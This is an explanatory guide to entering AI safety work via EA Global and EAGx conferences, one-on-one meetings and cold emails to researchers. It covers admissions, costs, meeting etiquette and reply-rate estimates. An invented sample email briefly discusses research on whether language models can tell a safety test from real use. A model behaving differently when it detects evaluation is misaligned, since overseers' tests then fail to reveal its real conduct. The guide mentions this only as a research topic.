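# Entering AI safety through EA Global, one-on-one meetings and cold emails

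## What is EA Global, and who gets in?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or because a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Some people do technical research, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour or working out what happens inside them. Others work on governance, the laws, standards and company policies that constrain AI developers. Their employers also need recruiters, managers and operations staff, so people can enter the field through those jobs too.

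Many of these people came to the field through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways to do good. Its members also work on global health, farm animal welfare and pandemics. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) organises the movement's main conferences. 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit from the same movement, has long urged its readers to consider working on AI risk. The philosopher William MacAskill co-founded both, according to the speaker list of EA Connect, CEA's online conference.

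AI safety has no licence or standard degree, so newcomers can't look up the steps to entry as a would-be doctor can. People in the field hold much of the information newcomers need, such as which teams are hiring or whether a research idea is already stale, and they also offer the mentoring and jobs. Mentorship programmes, which are structured fellowships such as MATS that match newcomers with researchers, are a more formal route but have limited places. Warm introductions, made through a mutual contact, help only those who already know someone. The usual advice to everyone else is to attend an EA Global conference and book one-on-ones (short meetings between two attendees), and to send cold emails (messages to people they have never met).

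### Formats and dates

EA Global (EAG) is a series of selective conferences run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). It serves the whole effective altruism movement, so AI safety newcomers attend alongside malaria researchers and people who campaign against factory farms. CEA says the events last two or three days and draw from several hundred to over a thousand attendees. The official programme consists of talks and workshops. Much of the networking is arranged through Swapcard, an app that opens a week or two before the event and lets attendees read one another's profiles and request meetings. Many conversations also start unplanned at meals, meet-ups and speed-meeting sessions.

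Three other formats surround it.

| Format | Who runs it | Whom it serves | Length | 2026 dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Global | CEA | People already acting on EA ideas, or planning to | Three days | San Francisco (13–15 February), London (29–31 May), New York (16–18 October) |
| EAGx | Local organisers, with CEA's money and support | People from the region who know the core ideas and want to act on them | Two or three days | Mexico City (March), Stockholm (April), Washington (May), Berkeley and Singapore (August), India and Oxford (September), Berlin and Melbourne (November) |
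| EA Summit | Local organisers, with CEA's support | Mostly newcomers | One day | Fifteen or more, from Helsinki (28 February) to Bengaluru (13 December) |
| EA Connect | CEA | Anyone | Three days, online | None on CEA's calendar; the last edition ran on 5–7 December 2025 |

EA Global's *Upcoming conferences* lists the next two EAGs as San Francisco on 19–21 March 2027 and London on 28–30 May. CEA hopes to confirm a third on the US East Coast.

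For many people, EAGx will be the realistic first event. By the series' tenth anniversary on 30 April 2026, local teams had run 67 EAGx conferences and, from 2024, 18 Summits. CEA counts more than 24,500 attendees across both formats, in 20 countries. The largest EAGx, in Boston in 2022, drew 935 people.

EA Connect works differently from the other events. According to *EA Connect 2025* (2025), registration for that year's event was free and open to everyone, and took about a minute. But only people accepted to an EAG or EAGx for 2024, 2025 or 2026 could book one-on-ones with each other. Everyone else could book only with volunteer mentors. CEA explained that newcomers at past events had gained more from structured mentoring than from unguided networking.

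### The application

One application form covers all the EAGs in a calendar year. The form is short, with about three questions on the applicant's work and plans, and CEA accepts answers in bullet points. A CEA staff member reads each application, and one or two others also read borderline cases. Reviewers may search for the applicant online, read a LinkedIn profile or contact a referee. EAGx teams run their own admissions, with their own standards.

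The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) aims to answer applications within two weeks, and faster near a deadline. According to its *EA Global* listing for San Francisco 2026, applications closed on 1 February and every applicant would get a decision by 4 February, nine days before the event began. Deadlines for the other two EA Globals that year fell nineteen days before the event. Anyone who needs a visa has to apply much earlier. Attendees must be at least 18.

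CEA has changed the admission criteria several times, and at one point experimented with favouring people who were not yet deeply involved, so old forum threads are a poor guide. The current criteria date roughly from 2023. In November 2025, IvanB's *Applications are now open for EA Global 2026!* referred applicants to CEA's overview of the criteria for the 2025 round, and in late October 2026 CEA's conference page still described the same audience. Applications are therefore best written to the 2025 criteria, at least until CEA says otherwise for 2027.

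CEA uses two main criteria to assess applicants. The first, which it calls EA context, is whether the applicant understands the movement's core ideas. Reviewers care more about evidence of thought than years of involvement, and applicants may disagree with the consensus if they show their reasoning. The second is whether the applicant can make progress on a useful career path, or help others do so, and would gain or contribute enough at this particular event. Being unsure which path to take doesn't count against an applicant. One of CEA's examples of a good answer comes from a doctoral student in molecular biology who explains why they are leaning towards one field and exploring another.

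One of CEA's examples of a weak answer is from an applicant who says they plan to start an AI safety organisation but gives no details and no relevant experience. CEA also turns away people who mainly want to learn about EA or meet like-minded people. In 2024 it relaxed the first criterion for people in mid-career or later, so someone with fifteen years in non-profit governance and operations might get in even if they know little about EA. CEA does not favour one cause over another and sets no target for the number of attendees working on AI safety.

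Most applicants get in. CEA approved 76% of 5,988 applications in 2022, 76% of 4,036 in 2023 and 84% of 3,460 in 2024. These rates cover only people who thought it worth applying, so a complete beginner may not have an 84% chance. Still, they are much higher than many people imagine. David Solar, one of the organisers, made the same point in *David Solar's quick takes* in May 2026, and advised anyone working on or "seriously exploring" an important problem to apply.

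Cost also limits who can attend. The default EAG ticket is $500, though students and job seekers can ask for a free one on the application form. The default was £200 in 2023, according to *EA Global 2023 applications are now open*, and CEA now puts $500 at about £400, so the price has roughly doubled. EAGx prices vary, and many of those events have a free option. EA Global reserves travel and accommodation funding mainly for people who earn under $50,000 a year and have no employer or university to pay, according to *Travel Support*. Reviewers decide on admission before they can see a travel request, so asking doesn't affect an applicant's chance of admission. But CEA refuses many requests. The organisers of EAGxCDMX, the Mexico City conference, told applicants to plan as if they would get no grant, and said a refusal probably reflected limited funds rather than a judgment of the applicant.

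Cost appears to exclude roughly as many people as admissions does. CEA rejected about 540 applications in 2024. That year, 216 people cancelled because they could not afford to come, and 360 did not attend the San Francisco Bay Area and London events after CEA declined their travel requests. Some of the 360 may have had other reasons, and the groups may overlap.

### The dispute over rejection

In July 2022 Constance Li, a physician in New Jersey, commented on a Facebook post about disillusionment with EA. The comment spread on Twitter without her name and helped start the fiercest public argument yet about EA Global admissions. That September she identified herself and published her applications and correspondence.

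Li found EA in 2010. As a student she ran a campaign for cage-free eggs at Rutgers University that, by her figures, has since shifted more than $2 million of the university's spending. She became a doctor because EA career advice at the time favoured earning to give, or taking a well-paid job in order to donate. CEA turned her down for the London conference in the winter of 2021, then took four months to reject her next application, for Washington. She spent two hours on a third application and a friend recommended her to the admissions team, but CEA rejected it too and declined to give feedback. Her main cause was animal suffering, and her first thought was that EA no longer cared about it.

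The CEA staff member who had dealt with Li replied publicly that she had explained the initial decision to her in an hour-long call and had suggested EAGx as a better fit. She would not discuss the reasons publicly, partly because she worried that detailed guidance helps people game the process. Li then accepted that CEA had given her a distinct reason, but did not trust that it was the only one, or a good one. She also conceded that readers of her draft had spotted possible red flags in the application that she had missed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether CEA judged her correctly. Whether or not she should have got in, the case shows how a rejection affects an applicant when it arrives late and without a reason.

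Scott Alexander (2022) made a broader attack in *Open EA Global*, published between Li's Facebook comment and her own post, arguing that CEA should drop admissions altogether. About 1,500 people had attended the last EAG, against 13,000 at NeurIPS, the big machine-learning conference, so Alexander thought CEA was choosing to keep EAG small, and that this was a mistake. Alexander argued that rejection made committed people miserable or bitter, and that nobody could reliably spot promise. In his early twenties Alexander was teaching English in Japan on $20,000 a year, and the journalist Kelsey Piper was babysitting in exchange for room and board, yet by 2020 a student group of young overachievers was asking them for career advice. Alexander also argued that a filter for promise would favour people who fit the movement's existing ideas, although EA says it is looking for new ones, and that scrupulous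 people would not apply. Alexander had stopped applying so as not to take a student's place, and found two others in a group of five who had stopped for similar reasons.

CEA's lead on EA Global replied at length in the comments, and said Alexander was wrong on the last point. There was no quota and everyone above the bar got in, so nobody took anybody's place. Readers quickly produced acceptance emails that asked people to give up their spot if they could not come, and CEA had to rewrite them. Alexander was wrong about how admissions worked but right that people were being put off applying, and CEA now largely agrees. It suspects that many people who would clearly pass never apply, partly because they believe the bar is high.

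The case for selecting attendees is based on the one-on-one meetings, which attendees consistently rate as the most valuable part of the weekend. CEA's lead argued that people very new to the ideas get less out of these conversations, and that senior people, whom everyone wants to meet, might stop coming if the event were open. Alexander did not see why they would, since an expert on plant-based meat at EAG is already surrounded by epidemiologists and AI researchers and has to choose meetings deliberately whatever the size of the crowd. CEA responded that many good conversations are unplanned, so it matters who the average attendee is.

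That is plausible, but the public evidence is thin. CEA cited complaints that people are reluctant to voice openly, its advisers' opinions, and a 2022 survey from San Francisco in which 34% of attendees wanted a larger event, 53% the same size and 14% a smaller one. As CEA pointed out, all the respondents had been admitted, and the question was about size, not admission standards. Size no longer looks like much of a problem, since *CEA is growing again* (Angelina Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that EAG attendance rose 28% in 2025 while satisfaction also went up. But CEA kept the same admissions bar that year, so the growth doesn't show how open admission would work.

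After CEA published the 84% figure, readers raised a new objection, asking why it keeps a filter that removes so few applicants. CEA replied that the filter also deters people from applying, and that without it many more people would apply whom it would now reject. CEA may be right, but nobody knows how many such people the filter deters, or how many good candidates.

Nobody has measured well how many people EA loses by rejecting them from the conference. Alexander offered an openly invented estimate: if CEA rejects 1,000 people, perhaps 5% leave EA in anger or discouragement and another 5% drift away who would have stayed had they gone, for a loss of 100. At those guessed rates, CEA's roughly 1,440 rejected applications in 2022 and 540 in 2024 would mean about 144 and 54 people lost. CEA said an internal report had found a real but fairly small discouragement effect, with rejected applicants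 less likely to re-apply or engage. Constance Li objected that re-applying is a bad gauge because the form is pre-filled with earlier answers, so even discouraged people can easily resubmit it. She wanted CEA to survey the people it turned down, which seems the right test and an inexpensive one.

CEA's other defence is that admissions decisions assess a person's fit with one event, not their worth. *How CEA approaches applications to our programs*, from late 2022, calls people who work ordinary jobs and donate the historical lifeblood of EA, but also says that EAG is mostly for people facing other kinds of decisions. The distinction is real, since a devoted donor with nothing to ask or offer in a one-on-one could be rejected while an undecided graduate is admitted. But it is weaker than CEA suggests, because one of the criteria is the applicant's potential to do good. Someone who has organised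 their life around doing good will take a rejection as a judgement of that potential, whatever the email says.

CEA calls its admissions decisions subjective and says it sometimes admits people it should have rejected and rejects people it should have admitted. It once rejected an applicant who less than two years later was working at Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders in the field.

### After a rejection

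CEA has since met several of the critics' requests. It publishes its approval rates and criteria, as Constance Li had asked, and staff ask for more information when an application is too sparse to judge. In 2022 CEA conceded that it had no conference with open admission. EA Connect later became one, and the Summits now give beginners an easier start. EA Connect's two groups resemble a compromise that Alexander had proposed, an open conference with a restricted networking app. CEA's lead had opposed that idea at the time, fearing it would make some people feel second-class. CEA still rarely gives individual feedback, saying that it gets thousands of applications and often has nothing constructive to say.

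A rejected applicant can re-apply for a later conference the same year, once applications for the next EAG have closed. CEA says that it applies the same bar the second time and does not count the first attempt against anyone. The old answers reappear in the form, and the change most likely to help is adding detail about what the applicant has done so far, which roles or research questions they are considering and why, and what a few conversations at the event would help them decide. A named referee helps more than a mention of "my 80k advisor", because reviewers can check a name. Offering to volunteer does not help, because volunteers have to pass the same admissions process first.

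EAGx is the obvious alternative, particularly for someone who lives in the region, though its organisers also reject some applicants. A beginner can more easily meet the requirements for a Summit. An applicant with a particular researcher in mind can write to that person without anyone's approval.

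## How do newcomers use one-on-ones at a conference?

Regular attendees of EA Global and EAGx conferences usually advise newcomers to skip most of the talks and spend the time in one-on-ones instead. The conference app's slots last half an hour, and most conversations take 25 to 30 minutes.

### Why attendees prefer meetings to talks

Newcomers can use one-on-ones to get feedback on their own plans, which a speaker can't give to everyone in an audience. Kuhan and AW, who wrote a guide for the spring 2022 conferences, argue that the meetings are useful largely because this feedback comes so quickly. Within minutes of hearing a plan, the other person can point out a mistake or a better option. Meetings can also lead to references and job leads, and people say things in them that they haven't published. Nottingham had more than 20 meetings in New York and afterwards doubted, in *Field notes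 from EAG NYC*, that research on language models' behaviour was worth continuing, because the results were so fickle. A graduate student at the event had already switched topics for that reason.

SEADS analysed attendee surveys from 2016 to 2020 for CEA and found that recommending the event was more closely associated with feeling welcome and making connections than with enjoying the talks.

The other common argument for skipping talks is that organisers record most of them, so people can watch them later. But Chi, in *EAG talks are underrated IMO*, guesses that most people never do, and one commenter put the share at over 90%. Chi still thinks one-on-ones are best for people who are new and know few others. Going to a talk can also help people meet the speaker. Another commenter had talked to some speakers after their talks who later invested in the commenter's start-up or became customers,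 and thought that sitting through a talk showed more commitment than sending a request on an app.

### What 80,000 Hours recommends

80,000 Hours' *Meet people* gives attending an EA Global conference as its "top advice". For people who want to work on AI risk, it also lists the big machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and several smaller AI safety events, such as the FAR.AI Alignment Workshops and the ILIAD Conference. It also suggests joining a local group, taking an online course, or visiting a hub such as London or the San Francisco Bay Area, ideally around the time of an event.

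80,000 Hours is less positive about networking events in its career guide. *How to network towards a more fulfilling career* describes them as usually not the best option, because attendees start with little in common and often aren't the most useful people to meet. It also suggests replacing one-on-one coffees with a two-hour weekday evening gathering of 10 to 15 people. Its strongest recommendation is to find the right community. Its example is Tom Billington, who went to an effective altruism conference in 2018 and found an opportunity to start a charity for farmed fish. People he met there helped him get advice, seed funding and a place on an incubation programme.

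The two pages mostly agree, if EA Global counts as a community gathering rather than a generic networking event, but they differ on where someone interested in AI should begin. The guide, whose author now spends most of their time in AI-focused communities, recommends that newcomers to AI safety take a course with BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, then join its Slack and in-person events. It suggests EAGx for people who want to try out effective altruism. Someone who cares only about AI safety could reasonably take the course first and arrive at a conference with better questions.

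### Before the conference

In its FAQ, *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?*, CEA advises attendees to start by listing what they want from the event. One or two main goals will do for a weekend, but they should be specific enough to help attendees choose meetings, such as "decide whether to apply for policy fellowships this autumn" rather than "learn about AI governance".

Newcomers next fill in their Swapcard profile, which should say what they do, what they want to discuss and what they can offer. A project title or a link gives other attendees a reason to write, which a line like "Trying to get into AI alignment research" does not. Someone with no projects yet can name an idea they want to explore.

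Choosing whom to meet takes the most time. Gergő, who has attended about 20 EA conferences, scrolls through the whole attendee list, opens every promising profile in a new tab and reads them all before writing to anyone. This takes anywhere from three to more than six hours. Gergő starts on the Wednesday or Thursday of conference week, when most attendees have joined the app.

Zershaaneh, who collected networking tips from 80,000 Hours' career advisers, reports that people one or two steps ahead of a newcomer can be well placed to help and are often easier to book than the famous researchers newcomers tend to think of first. Kuhan and AW also suggest meeting peers, who can become study partners, and people who disagree with each other about the newcomer's main question. Hiring managers are worth meeting once a newcomer has a kind of role in mind. Someone aiming at operations work might also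 volunteer at the conference, which CEA recommends for testing event-running skills, but a daily shift of four to six hours leaves much less time for meetings.

Newcomers then request meetings. In *Advice for Sending Cold Messages to Busy People at EAG*, Nanda and Jemima (2025) recommend including a sentence or two of background, some evidence of ability, the help wanted, why the recipient can give it, and one concrete question. Requests to less busy people need far less detail. *Tips for asking people for things* describes a typical failed request, in which the sender states a profession and asks for 15 minutes of career advice. The recipient can't tell what advice the sender wants or whether they are the right person to give it.

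*5-Minute Advice for EA Global* recommends proposing a time in the first or second message and making it clear that the recipient can choose another. Gergő does this with acquaintances and people with similar experience. He messages sought-after people before sending them an invitation, because an unanswered invitation blocks a slot in the sender's calendar.

Preparation can be light. *5-Minute Advice* suggests that newcomers first search online for answers to their questions and imagine what obvious advice a smart person would give. They can then bring the questions that are still unanswered.

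### During and after the meeting

Both people may have come straight from another conversation, so it helps to begin with a one-line reminder of who they are and what each wants to discuss. An alarm set for five minutes before the end saves them from watching the clock. Notes are essential because the details blur after a dozen meetings. Kuhan and AW also recommend turning vague intentions into plans with dates. "I want to think more about my career" might become "I'll apply for career advising by Thursday and tell you when I've done it."

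Zershaaneh's advisers suggest ending a one-on-one by asking who else it would be useful to talk to. The same question also works when someone declines a meeting. Mentioning who suggested the contact can speed things up a lot. One first-time attendee in Boston heard about a useful contact at 20:55, sent a message that named the person who had suggested it, with their permission, and had a meeting at 21:30.

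After a one-on-one, the newcomer should send a short thank-you and whatever they promised, preferably by email, since people stop checking Swapcard once the conference ends. 80,000 Hours' career guide also recommends the "five-minute favour", a small piece of help such as an introduction or a reading suggestion, which even a beginner can offer.

### Researchers and hiring managers

A researcher is a good source on the work itself. Newcomers can ask what the researcher did last week, which questions in the area now seem outdated, and what small project would show whether a newcomer is suited to research. They should read the researcher's relevant posts or papers first. Nanda and Jemima point out that a meeting is a poor use of time if a blog post already answers the question.

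A hiring manager knows what evidence would persuade an employer, and 80,000 Hours' *How to actually get a job* recommends looking at an application from the employer's side. In BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, managers in technical, policy and communications work said they mainly struggled to find people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk. A few impressive projects could count as a track record, so a newcomer might describe their best project to a hiring manager and ask what it fails to prove. Someone closer to applying can ask what the interviews involve. *Tips for cracking the AI safety technical interview* recommends asking which kinds of safety question apply to the role.

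Asking outright for a job is a mistake with either. *Strangers calling* similarly recommends against contacting a stranger only to get a referral.

### How many meetings to book

*5-Minute Advice* recommends 20 one-on-ones. Gergő has 20 to 25 over three days and initiates about 90% of them. Kuhan and AW suggest three to eight hours a day, or 6 to 16 half-hour slots. They expect the best meetings to be more than 100 times as valuable as the median one, so they suggest searching for outliers. That figure is a guess, but if it's roughly right, it's a reason to choose meetings carefully as well as to have many.

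*Numerical Breakdown of 47 1-on-1s as an EAG First-Timer* is the best-documented attempt to hold more one-on-ones than usual. Its author attended EAG Boston in autumn 2023 while working unpaid for StakeOut.AI, a new AI safety non-profit, and wanted people to find faults in the non-profit's plans. Other attendees had said that four to ten meetings were typical and that 30 was very tiring.

| What the author counted | Number |
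|---|---|
| Conversations on Swapcard | 106 |
| Started by the author | 93 |
| No reply to the author's message | 25 of those 93 (27%) |
| One-on-ones held | About 47, of which 43 were Swapcard bookings |
| Calls agreed for after the event | About 7 |
| Conversations that produced notes or follow-up tasks | 59 |

At half an hour each, the author's 47 meetings would take 23.5 hours, or more than nine hours a day over two and a half days. The author took slots from early morning until 21:30, planned toilet breaks around them and went to only two or three talks. They estimated that at least 80% of the meetings were useful. One of the best was with someone who had written funding proposals and could list the non-profit's next steps. After flying home, the author felt ill and took a day off to recover, but would do it again.

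The reply rate is the most encouraging number, since it came from a first-timer who had also written to well-known people. The account is weaker evidence that booking 47 meetings is worthwhile. The author judged the meetings' value within about a week and had an unusual reason to want so many, because each new critic might spot a different flaw in the same plan. Someone choosing between two career paths will probably start hearing the same answers after far fewer meetings.

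Commenters on that post warned about burnout. One favoured going all out but still recommended keeping some slots free, because on the first day of an earlier conference they had changed their mind about whom to meet. A commenter on *5-Minute Advice* also argued for booking fewer meetings in advance, especially for Sunday, and another found that the best meetings ran to about 45 minutes because nobody had to leave. A commenter on Kuhan and AW's guide would rather spend two hours with a group of four than have four separate half-hour meetings.

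The harshest critic, commenting on *Avoiding some 1:1 Pitfalls at EA Global/x*, said endless one-on-ones were the main reason they never wanted to attend another EA conference. The critic argued that it's awkward to leave a 25-minute meeting after two minutes, and that attendees can't greet an old friend without interrupting somebody's appointment. When another commenter asked why they didn't book fewer meetings, the critic replied that this wouldn't change what everyone else was doing. That seems right, and organisers are better placed to fix the problem. At EAGxPrague in 2022, they offered no Swapcard slots for part of the event.

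Newcomers need scheduled one-on-ones more than other attendees do, because they have no old friends to run into. One attendee who had seven meetings at EAG New York in 2025 enjoyed the slower pace but came away with fewer contacts and fewer ideas to act on. Booking ten to fifteen meetings and leaving much of Sunday free seems sensible for a first conference.

### A worked example

A software engineer with six years at a payments company, for example, might use one-on-ones mainly to decide whether to try safety research or engineering roles at safety organisations, and also to find a project that would strengthen an application. They might book 12 meetings, which would take six hours in total.

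| Day | Booked | Kept free |
|---|---|---|
| Friday afternoon | Two engineers who recently moved into safety, one peer facing the same choice | The opportunity fair, where organisations meet candidates |
| Saturday | Two researchers, two engineers on research teams, two hiring managers | Lunch, one talk, the evening |
| Sunday morning | One person who left research for engineering, two people at organisations the engineer might join | The afternoon, for people whom others suggest |

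The hiring managers come late on Saturday, when the engineer has heard enough to ask better questions. A request to one of Friday's engineers might read:

> Hi Ana, I've been a back-end engineer at a payments company for six years. This spring I sped up an open-source tool for testing language models, and two research groups now use my version (link). I'm deciding whether to apply for engineering jobs in AI safety or spend a year trying to become a researcher. I read your post about leaving a job like mine. What made you choose engineering, and would you choose it again? I've suggested Friday at 15:00, but any other time is fine.

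The engineer brings five questions:

1. To a researcher: which parts of your last project could a good engineer with no research experience have done?
2. To a researcher: what could I try in two weeks that would show whether I'm any good at choosing research questions?
3. To an engineer on a research team: how much say do you have over what the team studies?
4. To a hiring manager: if I applied today with this project, what would you still doubt about me?
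5. To everyone: who here has faced this choice and decided differently from you?

If the researchers mostly describe work the engineer would dislike, the engineer has settled the first goal by Saturday night and can spend Sunday on the second.

### When meetings go badly

CEA's community health team, which handles interpersonal problems, noticed a slight rise in complaints about one-on-ones in 2024. In *Avoiding some 1:1 pitfalls at EA Global/x*, Darnell (2025) stresses that the complaints concerned a small minority of meetings, and that the team hears about bad meetings more than most people do. Early feedback from the next Bay Area conference suggested that the rise hadn't continued.

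Many complaints were about ordinary rudeness. One attendee got no answer to at least a dozen meeting requests, and others met people who looked at their phones or showed no interest. Darnell asks attendees to answer requests, cancel early if they can't come, and warn the other person if they will be more than five minutes late. Someone too tired to concentrate should say so, suggest a walk or offer a call later. Complaints tend to cluster near the end of the event, when people are tired, which is another reason to leave gaps in the schedule. Darnell would rather an experienced person hold six decent meetings than ten where fatigue makes some of their feedback far too harsh.

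Others felt pushed towards a career change or left a meeting demoralised. One person needed about half an hour to recover from criticism that was mostly useful but too aggressive. Darnell recommends that advisers ask more questions before giving advice, and criticise the plan rather than the person. Advisers know little about a stranger's family, money or health, so a newcomer needn't agree to anything during the meeting.

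The more serious complaints involved unwanted touching and romantic approaches. One young woman received apparent job offers from people who were also asking her out. CEA's code of conduct prohibits using the app to arrange meetings for romantic or sexual reasons. Darnell recommends keeping about a metre apart and avoiding comments on people's appearance. Each conference has at least one community contact person, and attendees can report problems to them or through an anonymous form.

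## What makes a busy researcher answer a cold email?

The recipient of a cold email is busy with other work and loses nothing by ignoring it. Neel Nanda, who runs the Google DeepMind team that studies what happens inside AI models, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025 that he gets more email than he has time to answer. If he can quickly see that a reply would take less than a minute, there is a decent chance he will send one. An email that needs more time has to clear "a pretty high bar". He tells people who ask for mentorship to apply to MATS, because he does most of his mentoring there.

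Nanda enjoys mentoring and had mentored about 50 people in four years, but that is only about one new person a month.

These are one person's habits. The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, who gets fewer cold emails, endorsed almost all of the advice. But nobody appears to have tested it by sending AI safety researchers different versions of the same message.

### Writing for someone with a minute to spare

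Nanda advises senders to assume that the reader is busy and could stop at any point, so the request should come first and be something the reader can answer immediately. A reader can quickly answer "Did you try a larger model?", but a useful answer to "How do I get into AI safety?" depends on facts about the sender that the reader doesn't have. A stranger's email containing five to ten hard questions, some about emotional health, prompted *Guidelines for cold messaging people*. Its rules include keeping the introduction to one sentence and explaining how the sender got the address.

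People with more to say can write one paragraph and link to a separate document. Nanda likes getting emails in this format, since a 3,000-word email goes unread but an interested reader can click through.

Senders who want more than a minute of a researcher's time have to show why they should get it. Nanda wants them to boast, and suggests a phrase that makes this less awkward: "So to help you prioritise, here's some key info about me". Credentials help, but Nanda is often more interested in a contribution to a useful open-source library, or a specific role in a paper, than in membership of a well-known lab. A good question also shows ability. If someone proposes a sound extension to a paper, Nanda is willing to teach them when time allows.

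The choice of recipient may matter even more than the wording. As with one-on-ones, less famous people are easier to reach. Nanda recommends writing to a paper's first author, or to someone who joined the team in the last six months, rather than to the senior academic listed last. In governance, the equivalent would be the analyst who drafted a policy brief rather than the institute's director.

An email that asks a quick question should put the question before the sender's background, because someone who can answer in one line doesn't need to know much about who is asking. Nanda and Jemima put the background first in conference messages, which makes sense when the request is for a half-hour meeting and the reader has to decide whom to meet.

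### A weak email and its rewrite

Sam, an invented statistics graduate, writes to the head of a research team:

> Subject: Research opportunity
>
> Dear Dr Okafor,
>
> I hope this email finds you well. I am deeply passionate about AI safety, which I believe is the defining issue of our time, and I have long admired your esteemed work. I recently completed a master's degree in statistics and several online courses. I am a fast learner and would be grateful for any opportunity to join your team or have you as a mentor. Could we arrange a call to discuss how I might enter the field? I attach my CV, my transcript and a statement of my research interests.
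>
> Yours sincerely,
> Sam Whitlock

Sam asks for a job, a mentor and a call, all near the end of the email. Sam could have sent the same email to a different researcher without changing anything. Sam sends a second email to Priya, who joined Okafor's team last year and is first author on its latest paper.

> Subject: Did you paraphrase the prompts in your test-detection paper?
>
> Hi Priya,
>
> In your paper on whether models can tell a safety test from real use, did you check what happens if you paraphrase the prompts?
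>
> I reran your main experiment on a small open model. It told the two apart 78% of the time with your prompts but only 61% with my paraphrases, so it may partly be recognising familiar wording.
>
> You must get a lot of email, so here's some quick context: I finished a statistics master's in June and maintain the sampling code in an open-source forecasting library (link).
>
> My code and a two-page write-up are here (link). If you haven't tried this, I'll spend the next month testing larger models. Even a one-word answer would help.
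>
> Sam Whitlock

| In the rewrite | In the first version | What changes for the reader |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no question in the first sentence | Three large requests near the end | Priya can answer before reading the rest |
| The 78% and 61% results | "Long admired your esteemed work" | Priya may learn something about her own paper |
| Code that Sam maintains | "Passionate" and "a fast learner" | Priya can check it |
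| A link to two pages | Three attachments | Priya can skip it without missing the question |
| A plan for the next month | "Any opportunity" | Priya can see what her answer would affect |

Sam has not asked for mentorship, but a good exchange about the experiment could lead to it. Sam should check the paper's appendix before sending the email, because the question would look careless if the answer were there.

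Newcomers to other kinds of work can do the same without running an experiment. Someone interested in governance might ask whether a proposed reporting rule covers a particular kind of developer, and link to their comment on a public consultation. Someone who wants an operations job could point out a broken step in an organisation's event registration and offer to fix it.

### How many emails to send

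No one seems to have published a reply rate for newcomers who email AI safety researchers, and the nearest figures vary widely. For *What Happens Before?* (2015), Milkman, Akinola and Chugh emailed more than 6,500 professors at top US universities, posing as prospective doctoral students. About 67% got a response, and professors answered white men more often than other students. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, offered money for an interview to researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, and usually fewer than 5% replied. Professors expect to hear from prospective students, which may explain much of the gap. The first-time attendee in Boston got replies to nearly three-quarters of their conference messages, but they were writing to people who had come to meet strangers.

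If each email has a probability p of getting a reply, independently of the others, the chance of at least one reply from n emails is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At an assumed 5% each, 20 emails give a 64% chance, and it takes 45 to reach 90%. If extra care raised the rate to 20%, five emails would give a 67% chance, so Sam could do about as well with five careful messages as with 20 ordinary ones.

The outcomes are unlikely to be independent, though, because the same person writes all the emails and often repeats the same mistake. Suppose Sam's template is equally likely to have a reply rate of 10% or zero. The average is still 5%, but 20 emails now give only a 44% chance of at least one reply, and sending more can't raise that chance above 50%.

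Sam would also be slow to learn from silence whether the template is hopeless. After five unanswered emails, the probability that it is hopeless has risen only from 50% to 63%, and after 20 it is 89%. Asking a friend in the field to read the draft would be much quicker. A language model can also help, and Nanda gets harsher criticism from models by saying that a friend wrote the text and wants brutal honesty.

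SPAR, an online programme that matches newcomers with research mentors, has data on a similar question: whether applying to more projects improves the chance of acceptance. In autumn 2025 it accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects, 20% of those who applied to three to five, and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. If two independent applications give a 13% chance, six should give 34% and ten should give 50%. The actual 33% is just below that range, so extra applications seem to help, but by less than independence would predict. Even that benefit may be overstated, since stronger candidates may apply to more projects. MATS's *B9 — Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* raises the same problem about its own applicants.

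### Introductions and mentorship programmes

A cold email is free and the sender can write one today, but even a successful one rarely comes with money or a timetable.

| | Cold email | Warm introduction | Mentorship programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Usually none | Usually none | Often a stipend, though SPAR is unpaid |
| Structure | Whatever the two people agree | Whatever the two people agree | Fixed dates, a mentor and other participants |
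| Competition | Everyone else in the inbox | Less, for those who have a contact | Severe at the best-known programmes |

MATS will pay fellows $6,400 a month in its 12-week cohort starting in January 2027. It also covers housing, meals and travel, and gives those on technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for computing. A researcher who agrees to a fortnightly call can't match that support. Fellows on site also meet other mentors and researchers in the building, as *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* points out, whereas people in online programmes mostly talk to their own team.

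Places in research fellowships are scarce. MATS (2026) made offers to about 120 of roughly 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort, or 5.5%. Zsolt Kelly Bene puts the MATS rate at about 15% in 2024 and 4–7% more recently. Pivotal typically accepts around 3% of applicants and says that similar programmes take between 1% and 5%. MATS has moved to three cohorts a year to make room for more people.

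Applications can also take much longer than a good email. MATS said its autumn 2026 form would take one to two hours, but yeedrag, who documented a year of fellowship applications, spent 22 hours on MATS, including 13 on questions for particular mentors, and was rejected. Yeedrag's seven applications took about 60 hours in total and brought three offers. One of these began as a rejection from SPAR. It helped that two mentors had already interviewed yeedrag, because they got in touch to ask what had happened, and the organisers corrected what seems to have been a misunderstanding.

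A warm introduction has a similar advantage, because the reader can rely on someone else's judgement. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It found that employers learned more from having worked with a candidate, or from a trusted colleague's strong endorsement, than from credentials, interviews or even publications. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that a referee from an AI safety organisation was the best reference-based predictor that a mentor would rank an applicant in the later stages of the programme's main technical track. People with such referees may also be stronger candidates, so the reference itself may explain only part of that result.

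People who seek an introduction or send a cold email can also apply to a programme, and a researcher's comments on a small project could improve their application.

### Should newcomers stop applying?

*Stop Applying And Get To Work* argues that repeated applications train people to look competent when they could be learning to be useful, which it considers a poor use of time for anyone who thinks dangerous AI may arrive soon. Its author began moving full-time into AI safety in March 2025 and spent about seven months concentrating on applications, which became discouraging. The post recommends choosing a risk, picking one to three promising ways to reduce it, finding the people already working on them, and emailing those people specific offers of unpaid help.

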